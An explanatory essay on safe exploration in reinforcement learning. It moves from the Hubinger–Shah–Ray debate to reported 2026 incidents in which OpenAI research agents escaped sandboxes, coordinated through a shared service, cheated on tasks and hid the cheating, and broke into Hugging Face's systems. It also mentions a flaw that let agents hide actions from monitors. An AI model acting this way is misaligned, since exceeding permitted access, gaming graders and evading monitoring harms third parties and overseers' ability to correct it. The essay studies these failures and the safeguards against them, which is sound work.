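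The choice between writing down safety assumptions and relying on a mentor affects who can find the mistakes. Another engineer can check a claim about the steepest slope on a site before the robot moves. A mentor's knowledge may be impossible to write down, so a bad habit shows up only in the mentor's answers. The agent inherits the habit, since every guarantee from Plaut and colleagues is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, the theorems guarantee the agent about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. It makes sense to write down whatever engineers can measure, such as the pressure limit of a tank, and to use a mentor for skills like surgery that nobody can fully describe.

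In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent can either follow a baseline policy or abstain (do nothing). The algorithm learns only from situations familiar enough to guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, and otherwise it abstains. The agent doesn't need anyone to answer questions, but it still relies on outside knowledge that doing nothing is safe. This is true in the corridor with two doors, but not for a helicopter in flight.

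People can also use their knowledge to make the environment safer. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that parents arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable, and the child may break an arm but not a neck. The child can explore freely without knowing which falls are dangerous, because the parents know this and have put a gate across the stairs.

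## Whether harm during exploration is an accident

If a child climbs over the gate to reach a toy and falls down the stairs, the parents will call the fall an accident, even though the child meant to climb the gate. Harm during an agent's training raises the same question of what counts as an accident, because a failure that surprises the engineers may follow from steps the agent took deliberately.

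Three researchers argued about this online in 2019 and 2020. Evan Hubinger, who studies how trained systems can end up with aims their designers did not intend, proposed a new definition of safe exploration. Rohin Shah objected to it, and Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, replied to both.

### Two kinds of exploration

Shah distinguished across-episode exploration from within-episode exploration. Across-episode exploration is variation that the training algorithm introduces, such as the random moves in ε-greedy. A random move usually makes the current attempt worse, and the information it produces helps only in later attempts. During within-episode exploration, the policy itself gathers information that it can use in the same attempt. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Its training varied the health of a powerful monster called Roshan, so the system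 learned to go and check Roshan's health in the current game.

Shah reported that in machine learning, "safe exploration" usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. An engineer outside the system decides what counts as a mistake. A self-driving car explores safely in this sense if it finishes training without a collision.

Hubinger found the word "accident" unclear and considered three readings. If an accident is any failure the engineer did not intend, the term covers most of AI safety. If it is anything that earns a very low reward, it includes every failure to cope with a new situation. On the third reading, an accident is a failure that the agent itself did not intend and would not endorse afterwards. This makes sense only for an agent with coherent aims, and Hubinger argued that avoiding such mistakes is then just a matter of being more capable. Greater capability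 of this kind need not make anyone safer, as when a burglar learns to avoid the mistake of setting off alarms.

Hubinger therefore proposed defining safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration, so that the agent loses less reward from the variation it needs for learning. An agent trying to do well in the current attempt already has a reason to be careful, but the robot by the ledge falls because the training algorithm sometimes overrides its choice. He thought this mattered most when an agent learns while it is in use, since it might then crash a real car to gather data about crashes.

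Shah replied that he had only been reporting the field's definition, and that alignment researchers should not give an established term a second meaning. He agreed that the definition would not make sense for powerful AI systems, because it depends on the view of an engineer outside the system. He thought it worked well for current systems, since engineers can use their own knowledge to guide training, as they do with shields and human intervention. He also asked for an example that would count as improving across-episode exploration but not as preventing accidental mistakes, or the reverse. Hubinger said he was not sure how to give one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a single clear meaning.

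Such cases seem to exist. If the designer left vases out of the reward, the engineer would call a random move that breaks a vase a mistake, but the move doesn't lower the agent's reward. The engineer would also call it a mistake for a policy to prod a sleeping dog to find out whether it will move, but the prodding is within-episode exploration. In both cases the field's definition covers a harm that Hubinger's leaves out.

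### Exploring to serve an aim or to correct it

Hubinger also distinguishes capability exploration, which helps an agent pursue the aim it already has, from objective exploration, which helps it learn whether that aim is the right one. In his example, people want an agent to reach the end of a maze, but it has learned to look for a green arrow. In a larger maze, the agent will explore to find the arrow, but it has no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze so that people can show it which one is right. If it does only capability exploration, it gets better at pursuing the wrong aim.

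Shah thought objective exploration needed no new principle, because an agent that is uncertain about its objective will look for information about it whenever that information is worth what it gives up to get it, as it would with any other uncertainty. Hubinger answered that nobody knows which objectives such an agent should consider, how to build the agent, or how to check that they had built it. Shah also considered objective exploration almost unrelated to avoiding accidents and did not want both to be called safe exploration.

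Ray largely agreed with the other two but predicted, without much confidence, that episodes would eventually become obsolete, since people learn without dividing their lives into attempts. Once the boundaries between episodes fade, the two kinds of exploration become one. He also expected the line between accidents and other unwanted behaviour to blur. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but engineers would also like it to avoid movements that slowly wear out its joints. Hubinger accepted that the boundaries between episodes might fade but thought it would still matter whether training rewards exploration or merely imposes it.

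### Training runs that reached real systems

In 2020 the argument was mostly about simulated robots, which could do little harm during training. The same was true of language models trained with methods such as Safe RLHF, because nobody acted on their replies during training. This changed when developers began training language models as agents that run programs, edit files and use online services.

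In a typical episode, the agent receives a task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what it can affect. A grader scores the result, and the score is the reward. The training program runs many attempts with some randomness in each, which provides exploration across episodes. Within an attempt, the agent explores by listing files, trying commands and reading error messages. Deleting the sandbox afterwards resets the environment, but it does not undo anything the agent did outside the sandbox.

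OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs from May and June 2026 for several research models that the company did not plan to release. Many of the environments gave agents no internet access and no way to contact each other, but agents gained both through a shared internal service for installing software. On 12 May, one agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet, and by 4 July the agents' activity had caused the service to fail.

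OpenAI also found agents cheating on their tasks. One agent, assigned to recreate a piece of software, used a flaw in the testing interface to copy the original. Its written reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed, but it copied the software anyway and earned a high reward. Agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as one training run went on, and the training reinforced these attempts.

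Reward can make a rare, random act common. Suppose an agent randomly takes a forbidden shortcut in one attempt out of 10,000. In a million attempts it will do so about 100 times, and if the grader rewards the shortcut each time, later versions of the agent will take it more often.

The messages probably had a different origin. OpenAI deliberately trains some agents to delegate work to others, and it believes that agents not permitted to delegate generalised from that training. This account comes from OpenAI's own review of its records, and the company says only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened next.

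### The attack during evaluations

An evaluation measures what a model can do without updating it, so harm during an evaluation is not strictly harm during learning. The agent can still explore within each attempt, using habits it learned in training.

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. None of its models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a new message board. From there the agents got back onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

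The first accounts made the attack sound fairly innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were just completing a task and may not have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do, which is a fair description of exploration.

The transcripts published in August support the claim that the agents were trying to complete a task, but not the claim that they were innocent. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to finding a solution. Another noted that its task concerned a test program, not Hugging Face. It paused, but continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical or out of bounds, and refused to join.

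*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) looks at the reasons more systematically. It describes a total of six days' work by outside investigators at OpenAI's premises, on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access they could share. The agents tried many ways of hiding their cheating, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

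Breaking into Hugging Face also could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer through cheating, but they had read a published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

Shah attributed exploration across episodes to the training algorithm, because a policy learns to do well within its own episode. In July, however, these agents explored across episodes themselves. Some recruited others to give up their own attempts and end their runs early, so that the group could learn from how the scorer responded. Ray had predicted that episode boundaries would prove permeable, and here they did, though the immediate cause was simply that supposedly separate runs shared a service where agents could leave notes.

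The investigation is good evidence about the agents' stated reasons, since it drew on about 1,300 transcripts and OpenAI did not pay for it. It did not cover the earlier training runs, so it can't show how the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder (2026) reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate serious incidents to trace the "motives" behind the behaviour to the conditions of training and deployment.

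### Incidents that are harder to place

Some disclosures do not separate training from evaluation. On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had used government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a review of agents' internet use "during training and evaluation". Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research on public web pages, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

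Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* distinguishes the main cases. Agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. They obtained public census data using a developer's credentials they had found online. An agent that appeared to come from OpenAI tried a simple hack on a Department of Education site and failed. Transluce, the research group that found this attempt, said the agents' tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Some agents escalated when ordinary ways of finding an answer failed.

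The Decoder notes that Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

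### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

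OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. If an alert suggests that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, on-call staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in several components, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

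Some flaws probably remain after these repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood, in a separate pilot review, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

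### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's proposal would call for them while the agent is still learning, when safe exploration matters most.

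A safety case is less strict than the proofs behind shields and safe sets because it can rest on tests and expert judgement. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check their training tasks for loopholes, penalise agents that exploit them, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep records that agents can't alter. A serious alert would pause the run automatically. The guidelines also call for written dissents and approval by senior leaders.

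OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI also said that frontier training should have no live internet access for now, because it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research.

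Critics disagree about how much risk such a case may accept. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI treats its training as something that must go ahead, with as few incidents as possible. Heelan thinks a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi replies that some expected damage is acceptable if the company can afford to pay for it and does, but that unbounded damage may be a very different matter.

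Heelan asks for something like an almost-sure limit, while thezvi would accept a limit on expected cost if the worst case is tolerable. A limit on expected cost works only if someone can estimate how likely harm is and how much damage it would do, and OpenAI took months to discover some of its incidents. Heelan's standard therefore seems better for now. Cutting off internet access brings training closer to meeting that standard, though OpenAI's tests showed that agents could sometimes get around the barriers.

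thezvi also suggests counting an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, much as Saunders and colleagues counted attempted catastrophes in their Atari experiments. A record of actual harm would miss an agent that is safe only because something blocks it.

### Which limits the agents broke

OpenAI had built some of the limits into its systems, but others were only implied by the task.

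| Limit | Where it existed | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off the internet | Sandbox and network settings | Found ways around the settings |
| Work separately | Sandbox and network settings | Left each other notes on a shared service |
| Solve the security task by the intended method | A published description of the test, but not OpenAI's scorer | Cheated and tried to hide it |
| Recreate the software without copying it | Implied by the task | Copied it for a high reward |
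| Leave other companies' systems alone | Implied by the task | Broke into Hugging Face, though some agents refused |
| Follow a website's rules | Usage policies of some government sites | Sometimes broke them |

The settings restricted the agents' actions, like a shield, but nobody had proved that they covered every route. Some implied limits did influence behaviour, since agents raised them in their reasoning and a few acted on them. More explicit guidance might have helped. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym tasks when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its public product. OpenAI changed both together, so the result does not show how much the instructions contributed.

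By the engineer's standard, all these incidents were accidents because nobody at OpenAI intended them, but they were foreseeable. A team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitoring was running on those evaluations. The field's definition usefully directs attention to these human errors, which engineers can correct.

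The agents broke in deliberately. They worked towards it over several days, some after noting that they probably lacked permission. Their mistake was the false belief about the scorer. Without that belief, an agent might have left Hugging Face alone and just submitted its stolen answer. This supports Hubinger's claim that fixing an agent's own mistakes makes it more capable without improving its aims.

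His proposed definition fits the cases less well. Improving across-episode exploration might have kept some shortcuts from turning up in training, but the policies themselves did most of the harmful exploring, within episodes. His distinction between capability and objective exploration is more useful. The agents investigated the scorer thoroughly, but they did it to get a better score and tried to hide the evidence that would have helped people correct them.

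OpenAI now rewards agents for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This moves towards the kind of exploration Hubinger wanted, because it gives agents a reason to bring problems to people instead of working around them. But it only works if the agent recognises that something is wrong, and an agent that has learned to look for green arrows would not see a problem to report.
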